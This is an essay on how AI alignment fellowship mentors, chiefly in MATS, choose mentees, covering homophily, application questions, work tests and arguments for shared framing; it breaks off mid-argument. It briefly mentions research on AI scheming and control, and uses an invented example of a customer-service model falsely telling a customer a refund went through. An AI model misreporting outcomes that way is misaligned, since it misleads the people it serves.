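# How alignment mentors select mentees who share their assumptions

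## How alignment programs pair newcomers with mentors

AI alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Many newcomers enter the field through a short program in which an established researcher, the mentor, supervises them on a project for a few months. One such program is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a fellowship in Berkeley and London that calls its mentees fellows or scholars. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and about 2,200 people applied. A mentor might therefore have one or two places and far more applicants than they have time to interview.

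Choosing mentees is harder because alignment researchers disagree about what alignment research should be. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), part of a yearly survey of the field, lists core problems such as the difficulty of specifying human values and the reasons a goal-directed agent has to resist shutdown. It presents each as a challenge or assumption "in one particular view of the field". So a mentor who reads an application from someone with a different view has to decide whether that person is confused, interested in something else, or possibly right. It would be understandable if mentors mostly chose people who already agreed with them. Whether they do, and whether it matters, depends a good deal on what "agree" means.

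### Agendas and the bets behind them

An agenda is a line of research together with the bets about AI that make it seem worth doing. These are bets because much of the work is aimed at systems more capable than today's, and nobody can yet check whether it will help with them. Garg, a frequent applicant to fellowship programs, calls their projects "more like a bet than a menu" in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*.

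Two MATS streams show how widely research bets can differ. A stream is one mentor or group of mentors within a program, with its own agenda and its own places. Abram Demski's stream works on agent foundations. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Theory* describes the aim as clarifying and mathematically formalizing philosophical notions, such as agency and decision theory, that might be useful in plans to align a strong superintelligence. Demski wants to know when humans can justifiably trust an AI system, and the work consists largely of definitions and proofs. The bet is roughly that researchers don't yet understand agency well enough to say what an aligned agent would be, and that experiments on current models won't be enough to give them that understanding.

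Neel Nanda's stream starts from current models. Nanda works on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior from what happens inside it, and takes what he calls a pragmatic approach. He asks what stands between the present and a good position by the time of AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability), picks the problems that people can study on today's models, and uses whatever tool works, which is sometimes just reading the model's written-out reasoning. Typical questions are how to detect deception or why a model took an alarming action. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), this kind of work quickly produces monitoring and control tools with measurable effects. The approach assumes that enough of what researchers learn on today's models will carry over to later ones. Some people expect part of this assumption to fail,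 and the *Theory* list includes a small agenda on the possibility that later AI will run on a different computational substrate from the one interpretability assumes.

An agenda rests on a framing, meaning a mentor's assumptions about what the alignment problem is and what would count as progress on it. A tool that catches a current model lying is clear progress under one framing, but under another it is useful without advancing the main question. Framings and agendas don't correspond one to one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also hosts MATS fellows, looks for people with strong mathematics, as Demski does, but it studies the behavior of neural networks. Agendas also seem to have tended to cluster around individuals, since Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes its 2025 categories as "less charisma-based" than the previous year's. If so, it can be hard for a newcomer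 to join an agenda without also attaching themselves to the person it centers on.

### What a mentor provides

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a minimum of one hour a week with the mentor, plus messages in between. At ARC, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. A separate research manager helps with planning and stalled work.

A mentor also provides a project, or at least the boundaries of one, though how much the mentor decides varies. In a stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. Demski discusses topics with each fellow and aims to settle on one by the second week. In the summer 2026 "megastream", a coalition of mentors from Anthropic and other organizations, dozens of researchers pitched projects, and fellows had about a week to try some before stating preferences. According to MATS, one biosecurity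 mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort lets fellows scope their own project, subject to the mentor's agreement. Sharing the mentor's assumptions beforehand presumably matters most where the mentor fixes the direction. A fellow who doubts that defensive benchmarks are worth building has no other direction to choose within that stream, whereas a fellow in the megastream can choose another pitch.

Mentors also influence who advances. After the main program, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which requires a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. In recent cohorts, about 80% of applicants were accepted. MATS (2026) estimates that the extension makes up around 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program, so more than half of the research time on offer depends on that endorsement. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data dated 10 May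 2026, also found that references from people at AI safety organizations were a stronger signal of selection into the program than any other type of reference. The analysis appears to be internal and machine-assisted, and it has not been peer reviewed, so its numbers are exploratory. Many mentors work at AI safety organizations, so a newcomer who impresses one can leave with a reference that helps in the next application.

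### Three things to agree about

A mentee can share a mentor's premise, bet or taste. People who complain that mentors "pick people who think like them" often treat these as the same thing.

The premise is the field-wide one: advanced AI may be catastrophic. MATS treats something close to it as a condition of entry to the whole program, whatever the stream. Its advice to applicants asks for "clear mission alignment" and says that they should already be familiar with AI risk models. (Being familiar with a model of risk is weaker than believing it, and the advice doesn't say how much of each a reviewer expects.)

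Some mentors seek applicants interested in a single research agenda. ARC, for instance, encourages applications from people who would be excited to work on the direction described in a particular blog post. Someone could be excited by a research direction while thinking it unlikely to work, but they probably wouldn't stay excited for very long.

Taste is a mentor's sense of which problem to work on next and which method to try. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, values a good sense of next steps in a mentee but puts more weight on fast execution, because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone speed from scratch. His steering can make up for a mentee's lack of taste, but a mentor with less time to steer might have to choose mentees who already have it.

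People's views on how likely an AI catastrophe is don't determine which research they favor. Someone can think catastrophe quite likely and also think that agent foundations is far too slow to help. A machine-learning researcher can find the talk of catastrophe overblown and still believe that looking inside models is the right way to make them reliable. Two people who agree on both the risk and the research approach can still disagree for months about which experiment to run.

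If every mentor requires applicants to accept the premise, doubters can't enter by this route, whichever agenda they would have joined. If each mentor requires only a shared bet, most applicants may still find a place, but each agenda fills up with people already convinced of it, and applicants whose own bet has no mentor are left out. When mentors select for taste, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether they are recognizing good judgment or just judgment similar to their own.

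### Homophily, and where it comes from

Sociologists call the general pattern homophily. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) define it in *Birds of a Feather* as more frequent contact between similar people than between dissimilar ones. They use an older distinction between status homophily, which covers traits such as race, age and education, and value homophily, which covers attitudes and beliefs. Shared assumptions about alignment fall under value homophily.

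Mentors and mentees can think alike even if mentors have no preference for similar mentees. *Homophily in Voluntary Organizations* (McPherson and Smith-Lovin, 1987) distinguishes choice homophily, which comes from people's preferences, from induced homophily, which comes from who is available to choose. *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) formally defines induced homophily as the level that random mixing within a group would produce, given who is in the group, and choice homophily as anything above that level.

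Suppose 50% of all applicants to a program share a certain mentor's bet, compared with 80% of those who apply to that mentor's stream and 90% of those the mentor selects. The bet is then 40 percentage points more common in the mentor's group than among the program's applicants. A mentor who drew names at random from the stream's applicants would reach 80% on average, so 30 of those points are induced by who applies to the stream and only 10 come from the mentor's choices. An observer who compared the selected group with the whole applicant pool would wrongly attribute all 40 points to the mentor's choices.

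Much of the 30 could come from applicants choosing mentors they already agree with, rather than from mentors choosing them. Kossinets and Watts make a similar point about students who pick a university for the mentors and peers they expect to find there. The rest could come from the program's earlier screening, if it let through more people of one outlook.

Even the last 10 points may not all be due to mentors preferring applicants who share their assumptions. If the applicants who accept the bet also tend to have more relevant experience, a mentor who looked only at experience would produce the same excess. McPherson and colleagues give a similar warning about their own measure of homophily beyond the baseline, which also picks up similarity that arises through other, correlated traits.

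Kossinets and Watts followed the e-mail of 30,396 people at a large US university over one academic year. Similar people were more likely than average to form new ties, but new ties also formed disproportionately between friends of friends and between people who shared a class or group. The two mechanisms reinforced each other, and Kossinets and Watts concluded that even a modest preference for similar people can compound over many rounds into striking homophily. Alignment has rounds of this kind to the extent that mentees later become mentors.

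The comparison is limited because the e-mail study dealt with traits such as age, gender and academic major. Those traits barely change within a year, so Kossinets and Watts set aside social influence, the tendency of people who know each other to grow alike. But beliefs about alignment can surely change within twelve weeks of working beside someone with strong views. Agreement at the end of a fellowship is therefore poor evidence of how mentors selected their mentees, and the useful data are those collected when people apply.

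### How MATS admitted its summer 2026 cohort

MATS has data from that point. It describes Summer 2026 as its first cohort with a centralized review; before that, each stream reviewed its own applicants. According to the May analysis, review was already partially centralized in the previous cohort, so the change was less abrupt than this description suggests. Admission to the Summer 2026 cohort had three stages.

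In Stage 1, applicants described their background, experience and motivation and picked one or more of five broad tracks: Empirical, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory, and Compute Infrastructure. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum bar and made non-binding suggestions of suitable streams. In Stage 2, a language model scored the remaining applicants' materials against rubrics, and in the empirical track a composite of those scores determined who advanced. Applicants applied to particular streams only in Stage 3. Mentors reviewed them, invited many to interviews or work tests, and drew up ranked lists. MATS made offers to people near the top of those lists and put the others on a waitlist.

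MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a part of the same May analysis, gives the funnel:

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of previous row | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent in an application | 2,203 | n/a | 100% |
| Cleared the automated screen of Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Went on to apply to streams (Stage 3) | 804 | 40.4% | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 64.6% | 23.6% |
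| Placed on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 66.7% | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on the waitlist, so "ranked" in these data means an offer or a waitlist place. By this count, 1,399 people, nearly two thirds of the total, left the pool before the stream reviews, and the streams then did not rank 615 of the remaining 804. If mentors prefer applicants who agree with them, that preference would show up mainly in the stream reviews, after central scoring and applicants' own choices had already shaped the pool. Nanda is an exception because he runs his own selection in parallel.

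The counts in the middle of the funnel are less reliable than those at the ends. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, from the same set of analyses, counts 1,059 applicants in Stage 3, compared with 804 in the funnel, and does not explain the difference.

There are some hints of self-selection in the numbers. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 went to the stream they had ranked first and 66 to one of their top three. Streams ranked 75 of the 229 Stage 3 applicants who had picked the Theory track (33%), compared with 147 of 638 (23%) for Empirical. The May analysis attributes the stronger conversion in Theory partly to a smaller and more self-selected pool. That may be right, but applicants could pick several tracks, and a preference list doesn't record whether they chose a mentor for shared beliefs, fame or a good match of skills.

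Later cohorts kept the stages in roughly the same order, with the program screening applicants before mentors choose among them. For autumn 2026, MATS moved the choice of streams into Stage 2, after standardized assessments in certain tracks. MATS describes three stages for winter 2027. The first is a general application with a 20-minute reasoning test. In the second, empirical applicants take central assessments, other applicants go straight to choosing streams, and everyone who advances chooses streams. Mentors review applicants in the third. There are now seven tracks, and a matching process uses rankings from both mentors and applicants to settle the offers.

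### Other programs

In Anthropic's four-month Fellows Program, the company's researchers mentor fellows in tracks ranging from AI safety to economics and policy, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, with mentors from OpenAI's staff. It prioritizes research ability, technical judgment and execution when selecting fellows, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). GovAI, which works on AI governance, runs seasonal fellowships in which each fellow does a research project with expert guidance. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) covers the round from January to April. SPAR, Pivotal, AI Safety Camp and MATS publish lists of projects or mentor streams, which Garg collected.

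MATS has added a program that doesn't pair researchers with mentors in the usual way. The Residency, which opened to applications in August (MATS, 2026), takes up to 30 experienced researchers a year and gives each of them 6 to 24 months to pursue an ambitious agenda with a high degree of independence. The Residency team reviews the applications, with input from advisors where appropriate, so applicants don't need to persuade a particular mentor to accept them.

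## Application questions, work tests and required reading as filters

Applicants to an ordinary MATS stream, unlike applicants to the Residency, have to persuade a particular mentor. They do so by answering the mentor's questions, completing a work test (a research or coding task), or showing that they know certain literature. Even a mentor who sincerely wants only the ablest applicants can accidentally select for agreement, though few would ask about it directly. The mentor might write a question that takes a contested assumption for granted, or read disagreement as weak reasoning when marking the answer. The preparation can also take so long that mainly people who already like the agenda apply.

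### The questions Soares and Hebbar set in 2022

MATS had 17 mentors for its winter 2022 cohort. Each stream had its own selection questions, and MATS warned applicants that some could be "quite hard". It judged applications on the answers and on prior research experience.

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran one of the streams with Vivek Hebbar. Their application problems appear in an October 2022 forum post, *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*. Applicants had to attempt at least one of the first two. Soares and Hebbar called the problems "basically research questions", and MIRI planned prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers.

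In Problem 1, the applicant picks a proposal for aligning AI and a specific task for the AI, such as guarding a diamond in a room. They describe the training process in as much concrete detail as they can. Then they go through "Eliezer's doom list", a set of arguments by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky for expecting alignment to fail, and choose two or three. For each one they explain, in about 250 words, what it means for the proposal, whether it is valid, what would go wrong in training if it is, and where it has loopholes. Finally, they suggest a way around one of the arguments in about 200 words. The full answer is about 700 to 950 words, not counting the description of the training process.

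In Problem 2, the applicant assumes a computer with unlimited speed and memory and designs an AI that would maximize the amount of diamond in the universe rather than serve human values. They write the design, ideally in detailed pseudocode, and list every difficulty they notice.

Soares and Hebbar explicitly asked for flaws in the arguments, and an applicant could reject every argument they discussed, so it would be unfair to call Problem 1 a test of belief in doom. It was harder to reject the list itself as the place to start. Someone who thinks the main danger is companies deploying systems carelessly, or that researchers will only find out what goes wrong by training models and watching them, would have to write at least 700 words on arguments they consider irrelevant.

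Problem 2 makes a stronger assumption, that the core of the alignment problem would remain even without computing limits or the complexity of human values. This is a natural view for someone who thinks nobody knows how to give an AI any chosen goal, but the simplification removes most of the subject for people who think alignment depends on how real neural networks learn from data. A note added on 18 October partly accommodated the latter group. Under it, applicants who used deep learning had to specify the architecture and loss function, and explain why they expected the system to generalize as they claimed.

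The fourth problem was more open and let applicants read Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, or responses to it by Paul Christiano or DeepMind's alignment team, and analyze any point they had thoughts on, including a disagreement. But someone helping to run the stream confirmed in the comments on MATS's announcement that applicants had to answer one of the first two problems. They could therefore add a critique of the framing, but couldn't submit it alone.

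The instructions also give some idea of what the mentors would credit. For Problem 2, the mentors asked for all the difficulties and failed ideas, whether or not the applicant had found a promising scheme, and told people not to worry about polish. This is generous to applicants without a solution and probably a good way to see how someone thinks, but it probably also favors people who see a lot of difficulties. An applicant who thinks the problem is easier than Soares does will list fewer, and a mentor can't easily tell from a written answer whether the applicant has good reasons for optimism or has missed some difficulties.

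For the third, optional problem, applicants summarized one of several research agendas, which could mean reading 10 to 100 pages. A second copy of the exercises lists the choices as a report on eliciting a model's latent knowledge, an agenda called Acceptability Verification, or the work of another mentor, John Wentworth. Someone who already followed these debates had a large head start. MATS also advised that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. That advice seems sensible, but it gives applicants a reason to concentrate on the stream whose literature they already know. Any resulting similarity among a stream's applicants is induced homophily.

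Other mentors assumed less in their questions. *My SERI MATS application*, in which an accepted applicant published their answers, includes a question that began "Pick a risk that might be present in systems". (SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, ran the program in its early years.) Applicants had to accept that some risk was worth writing about, but they could choose which one.

### One skill, two questions

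An invented example may make the difference clearer. Suppose a mentor wants to know whether applicants can design an experiment that tells two explanations apart. The case is a customer-service model that told a customer their refund had gone through when it hadn't. The mentor could ask either of these:

- **Question A:** Which internal representation would you look for to find out whether the model was lying, and how would you check that you had found it?
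- **Question B:** Give two explanations for what happened, and describe an experiment that would tell them apart.

The applicant is a good experimentalist who doubts that anyone can yet read a model's intentions from its internals. Their honest answer to Question A is, "I wouldn't start with representations. I'd first check what message the refund system had returned, because the model may simply have passed on an error." The point is sound, but if the mentor's marking sheet gives four points for a plausible representation, four for a way to validate it and two for clarity, the applicant gets perhaps two out of ten. Another applicant knows the interpretability literature and proposes training a simple classifier on the model's activations for true and false statements, then testing it on new statements. They might get seven, though they may only have repeated a standard method.

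The skeptic answers Question B: "Either the refund system wrongly reported success and the model repeated it, or the system reported failure and the model claimed success anyway. I'd replay the conversation many times, changing only the system's message. I'd favor the first explanation if the model's claim changes with the message, and the second if the model claims success even when the message reports failure." This answer gives the mentor direct evidence of the skill they wanted to test. The interpretability enthusiast can do equally well, using activations if they like.

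A capable skeptic might answer Question A on its own terms, since people can reason from premises they reject and an applicant who wants the place has good reason to try. The skeptic would do better than two out of ten, but would be describing a method they have never used instead of one they know well.

Question B has drawbacks too. The mentor learns less from it about whether the applicant can work with a model's internals, which may be what the project needs. It also favors experimenters over people who work with proofs. A mentor who cared about what both questions test could ask both and mark them separately, so that a low score on the first wouldn't hide a high score on the second.

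### How much written answers count

MATS kept using mentor-specific questions after the 2022 cohort. For summer 2025, it said that each mentor would review applications independently, based mainly on the answers to their questions and on relevant research experience. For the winter 2026 cohort, MATS told applicants that mentors would rely primarily on their own stream's application but could also see what a person had sent to other streams. A mentor could therefore notice if someone had written as a convinced theorist for one stream and a convinced experimentalist for another.

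For winter 2027, MATS put more general material first. Applicants wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words and, for some tracks, answered one to three further questions. Most questions from individual streams then called for short responses, though some streams could ask for a longer research proposal. An applicant's framing seems most likely to matter in a proposal, because a reader's judgment of it depends partly on which problems they think are worth solving. A mentor who doubts that the problem is worth solving may not consider the merits of the method.

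Some evidence suggests that mentors don't weigh written answers very heavily. One applicant to the summer 2024 cohort, MATS 6.0, thought the answers were less decisive than they had expected. Some of the cohort's 40 mentors asked applicants to describe their research experience or propose follow-ups to published papers, while others asked conceptual questions about alignment or had applicants code a small experiment. The applicant wrote answers for 13 mentors, three of whom interviewed them. In total, the applicant received twelve interview invitations and five offers, including one from a mentor whose questions they had skipped for lack of time.

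Interviewers seemed most interested in two projects on the applicant's résumé, a benchmark for unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and work on testing what models can do autonomously. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience.

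This account comes from one applicant, who had an unusual number of interviews and warned that others' experience might differ. It still counts against the idea that mentors use essays to check for the right beliefs, because no interviewer asked why the applicant wanted to join that particular stream, and a mentor worried about beliefs probably would have. But relevant experience is also related to an applicant's assumptions, since someone who has spent months testing models for autonomy has usually decided that such tests are worth having. The most common interview topic was research ideas for a question the mentor already planned to study, and an applicant who thought it was the wrong question would presumably have had fewer ideas.

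### Neel Nanda's research task

Work tests let a mentor see what someone can do instead of inferring it from an essay or a résumé. Many technical streams have used coding tests, according to MATS's 2025 advice to applicants. These leave little room for a mentor's framing, because whether code runs doesn't depend on its author's views about superintelligence. MATS now also gives empirical applicants a central test of research taste, where the right answer is less obvious. Tests that resemble real research reveal more about an applicant, but a mentor's framing can influence them more easily.

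The best-known case is Neel Nanda's. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, for the round that closed in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem of their choice in mechanistic interpretability, his own branch of the field, and then send him a write-up of what they had learned. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary, and general learning beforehand didn't count toward the limit.

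Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant states a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and presents the analysis clearly. He values clear writing, good taste, technical skill, skepticism, truth-seeking and pragmatism. About 32 applicants then do a five-week online exploration phase, which ends in a two-week research sprint in pairs. Performance in the sprint largely decides which eight or so join the 12-week research phase. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same numbers for the following round.

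Most of these criteria would suit any experimental agenda. Taste is harder to separate from framing, because people's interest in a problem depends partly on what they think it could lead to. Nanda will consider good work on any problem, but says he "will be more excited about those matching my research interests".

Those interests have also changed. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda has been more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network completely. He now prefers his pragmatic approach and sets a higher bar for basic science. A careful reverse-engineering project would probably have excited him less in 2025 than the same project would have in 2023. An applicant can therefore work in a mentor's subfield and still disagree with the mentor's framing.

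Nanda does a good deal to offset this. He publishes a long list of problems he would like people to try, says he is fairly agnostic about techniques, and welcomes applications that surprise him. An outsider can learn what he wants without knowing anyone in his circle. An applicant who privately doubts the whole approach can also do well on a problem from the list, in which case Nanda may admit a dissenter without knowing it.

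The time the task takes is harder to avoid. Someone who has spent two years on agent foundations would have to learn the coding tools before spending 14 hours on the task, or 22 if they use all the time allowed. The MATS 6.0 applicant spent 31 hours on their entire application, including the interviews. An interpretability researcher would produce something close to a normal week's work, which might grow into a paper, but the agent foundations researcher would spend much of the time on skills they won't need if Nanda turns them down.

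Nanda knows the task demands a lot of applicants. He encourages them to use language models for coding and writing, which MATS forbids in applications unless a particular test or form permits it. He also gives them a file of papers, tutorials and code, about 600,000 tokens long, to load into a model. He designed the task to be useful whatever the outcome, and he recommends it to people who aren't sure whether they want to do interpretability. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him they enjoyed it enough to pursue a research career.

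In MATS 8.0, five of Nanda's eight scholars had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability when they started. This is decent evidence that the task doesn't select only insiders, but weaker evidence that Nanda admits people with different assumptions. Newcomers may not yet have views that could clash with his, and anyone who spends 12 hours on an interpretability task presumably thinks the field has some promise. Data on how many experienced people from rival agendas apply, and how they do, would be stronger evidence.

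Nanda's sorting also affects other streams. Five people who got no further than the exploration phase in MATS 8.0 found other mentors in the program as a result of taking part. Arthur Conmy has said he will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take on. This helps those applicants by giving them another chance without another test, but it also means other mentors are choosing partly from a pool that Nanda's preferences have already shaped.

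### Reading and stated interests

Applicants start sorting themselves when they read the stream descriptions, before they answer any application questions. A description can work as a prior-reading filter by stating or implying that applicants must already know a particular literature.

The preferred reading for Abram Demski's agent foundations stream has changed. In one 2026 version of MATS's *Abram Demski*, applicants must be able to read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility theory. Demski preferred people who also knew updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. He also wanted familiarity with logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, but considered it less important. A later version calls logical induction "a big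 plus" and describes two newer formalisms, natural latents and condensation, as useful. It no longer lists updateless decision theory among the things to know. Demski had made decision theory a lower priority to model something closer to what happens at AI companies.

This has an innocent explanation, since his current project uses logical induction heavily and a fellow who doesn't know it will spend weeks learning it. But students in many fields learn probability theory, whereas few people study logical induction unless they are already interested in this kind of alignment research. Preferring applicants who know it therefore also favors people who found the agenda worth months of reading. Someone who studied updateless decision theory to prepare for the earlier version would find that much of their preparation no longer counted.

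Demski also writes that the quality of fit is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". He applies the formula loosely, saying that a person with great depth in one and almost nothing in the other could still be an acceptable fit. Taken literally, though, it can make selection depend heavily on how he judges philosophical skill. If he scored both skills out of ten, an applicant with six for each would get 36 and beat a stronger mathematician with nine for mathematics and three for philosophy, who would get 27. But if the first applicant rejected one of his assumptions and he read that as confusion, giving them four for philosophy, their score would fall to 24 and the mathematician would go ahead. Others can't check whether someone has a sense of which assumptions and theorems are interesting in the way they can check a proof.

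Other mentors tie their streams to a particular body of work. MATS said that a summer 2026 stream on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to, suited people with "familiarity with control literature/tools". In autumn 2026, MATS offered a stream on scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Every project in it was to follow the direction of a single post. Another stream would build on *AI 2027*, a scenario report about rapid AI progress. ARC similarly asked for people who would be excited by the research in one blog post, though excitement is harder to acquire by studying than familiarity is. These descriptions save applicants and mentors time, but they also lead people who think the work is mistaken to apply elsewhere, so the mentor doesn't hear from them.

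Even choosing a track can involve taking a position. MATS says its theory track assumes that some of the hardest alignment problems won't yield to "simply scaling current empirical techniques". It says progress in its empirical track comes from working on real models "rather than reasoning from first principles alone". The two statements don't strictly conflict, and applicants can apply to both tracks. MATS also expects fellows in the empirical track to explain why a line of work reduces risk from frontier models, which goes beyond being able to run a good experiment.

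But many mentors ask for less, or for something different. One theory mentor, who works on how agents model and threaten each other, had "no required qualifications" and wanted applicants to show clear and curious thinking in any way they chose. Another, whose stream is in London, listed mathematical maturity, good communication and the ability to work there in person as essentials, according to MATS, but no alignment reading. In the empirical track, a mentor who builds benchmarks wanted fellows whose interests were as far as possible from "SF-related interests". It's hard to know how literally to take this, but it suggests at least a preference for people unlike the San Francisco AI crowd.

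Some mentors also accept applicants' own ideas. In the AI control stream, the mentor proposes several projects but lets fellows pitch others. In 2022, people could apply to MATS with their own proposal instead of joining a mentor's agenda, although MATS expected that route to be more selective. By contrast, according to MATS, one 2026 mentor offers a choice of concrete projects and warns that fellows "should not expect to work on" their own research idea. In a stream like that, an applicant with a rival agenda would have to put it aside for twelve weeks, even if the mentor was willing to admit them.

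MATS as a whole has tended to treat gaps in knowledge as fixable. Its ideal applicant for summer 2025 understood the field about as well as someone who had taken an introductory alignment course. Accepted applicants who hadn't taken the course had to complete it before the training phase. MATS now says prior AI safety experience isn't required, and in its August 2026 announcement it welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning background if they can show strong reasoning and research potential.

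In practice the bar is higher than this may sound. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, describes some tangible research output as effectively a requirement for getting in. MATS can expect this without requiring alignment experience, because the output could come from another field. A physicist with a good paper and no opinions about alignment can meet the requirement. So can a machine-learning researcher who has thought about alignment for years and believes that a particular mentor has the problem wrong, but dropping the experience requirement doesn't help that person with the mentor's own questions.

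## The case for choosing mentees who share the mentor's framing

A mentor can have good reasons to turn down a capable researcher who thinks the mentor has the problem wrong. The mentor has one or two places, perhaps an hour a week for each mentee, and a program that lasts about three months. Arguing about whether the project is worth doing could take up much of that time. Some of the case for choosing people who agree comes from debates about MATS. The more precise parts come from economists' models of companies and job applicants, which apply fairly well to mentors.

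### Leaving the choice to mentors

Simon Lermen, who had taken part in two MATS cohorts, started a discussion of the program's recruitment in *Simon Lermen's Shortform* in November 2025. He worried that some participants had never thought seriously about existential risk from AI. One commenter disagreed with his proposed fixes. They wrote that most senior researchers "have more good ideas than they can execute", so the field is short of people who can carry the ideas out. They added that alignment research had become technically harder, because keeping up with AI progress means working with complex training setups and infrastructure. On this view, a mentor with a long list of experiments needs someone who will run them well, and the mentor is best placed to judge who that is. The commenter was willing to defer "~completely" to mentors on how they choose mentees.

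The argument for giving mentors complete discretion only indirectly supports choosing mentees who agree with them, because it equally allows a mentor to pick fast engineers regardless of their beliefs. The commenter even thought that some useful work, such as building tools for alignment researchers, doesn't require believing in existential risk. But complete discretion also allows a mentor to choose mentees who share the same bet, and the point about execution gives the mentor a reason to do so, since someone who would rather work on another problem may not execute this one well.

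MATS seems to have worked roughly this way. Around the time of MATS 6, yams, a forum commenter writing as MATS staff, said that mentors pick scholars on their own criteria and that the program offers support but hardly interferes. The criteria differ so much that mentors rarely compete for the same top picks. If all mentors ranked applicants on a single scale of ability and read the evidence the same way, they would mostly want the same people, so they can't all be doing that. But different project needs could explain the pattern just as well as different beliefs could. For example, ARC wants strong mathematicians, and a stream that builds benchmarks has less use for them.

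Under this arrangement, MATS decides which views get a place by choosing the mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied and together asked for 223 scholars. MATS expected to accept about 80 scholars, or 36% of the number requested. It aimed to base its choice of mentors on expert opinions about research directions, drawn from a range of perspectives within the field. This suggests that the program can maintain a variety of views by picking mentors who disagree with one another, while each mentor builds a team that agrees. The program as a whole could then contain as many views as it would if every team were mixed.

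That only works if the mentors are varied. The commenter who favored deference also observed that mentors increasingly want to do empirical research. If that's right, leaving admissions to mentors will shift the mentees toward empirical research too, even if each mentor chooses reasonably.

The claim that execution is the bottleneck has some support from people who hire in the field. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and reported a strong current preference for researchers who can quickly run experiments on established agendas. The report summarizes impressions from interviews, and people hiring for permanent jobs may not want the same things as mentors. The interviewees also described a more basic shortage, of senior people who can supervise. Organizations responded by hiring people who need very little supervision. Interviews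 for an earlier report had similar findings. According to yams, each of these agendas could probably use more than 100 people to run experiments if there were enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money.

So mentors may lack time more than they lack help. A mentor who is short of time benefits from an extra person only if that person can work mostly alone, which makes shared assumptions look more useful than they did under the execution argument alone.

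Demand for execution may also not last. Most of the technical organizations in the MATS Research interviews expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. According to the report, training people to set agendas may already be worth more to the field as a whole than training people to work on existing ones.

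In the LessWrong discussion, the defender of deference claimed that good ideas are plentiful, and another participant objected that the field lacks ideas likely to solve alignment. The defender replied that by "good" they meant ideas with the best available combinations of tractability and usefulness. They didn't expect anyone to solve alignment outright, but thought that many incremental advances in parallel might get close enough. Their claim therefore depends on their framing. Someone who thinks alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough won't see a surplus of good ideas, and may think mentors are hiring people to work on the wrong ideas.

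The commenter later qualified their view. They wrote that mentors should still have a large say but are likely to be "myopic", optimizing only for getting the current project done. MATS might want to counterbalance this by also looking for people who will reduce existential risk over the long term. The commenter thought MATS could do this without giving up much technical skill, since it received 100 times as many applications as it could accept. That figure seems too high, at least for summer 2026, when MATS received about 17 applications for each offer, though even that ratio leaves a good deal of room to choose.

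This concession is substantial because a mentee may stay in the field for decades after a project of ten or twelve weeks, although the mentor is still the best judge of who will finish the project. A mentor's discretion is therefore easiest to defend when it covers things that affect the project, such as skill, taste and perhaps willingness to work on the approach the mentor is betting on. It is much harder to defend when the mentor uses it to decide whether someone's views on AI risk should keep them out of the field or let them in.

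### What shared beliefs let a mentor delegate

The economist Eric Van den Steen has a more precise account of why a busy person would want to work with like-minded people. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) explains how people in a firm come to share beliefs and values. *Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) works out how those shared beliefs and values affect the firm, to predict what happens when two firms with different cultures merge.

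The argument starts from the assumption that people can disagree about the best way to do something even if they want the same result and have the same information. Economists call this having different priors. Neither person takes the disagreement as a sign that the other knows something they don't, so each expects the other to make worse decisions. The argument also requires that the worker make some decisions alone and that the manager care how they turn out. Under these conditions, a manager will prefer a worker who would decide as the manager would, because the manager thinks those decisions are the most likely to succeed.

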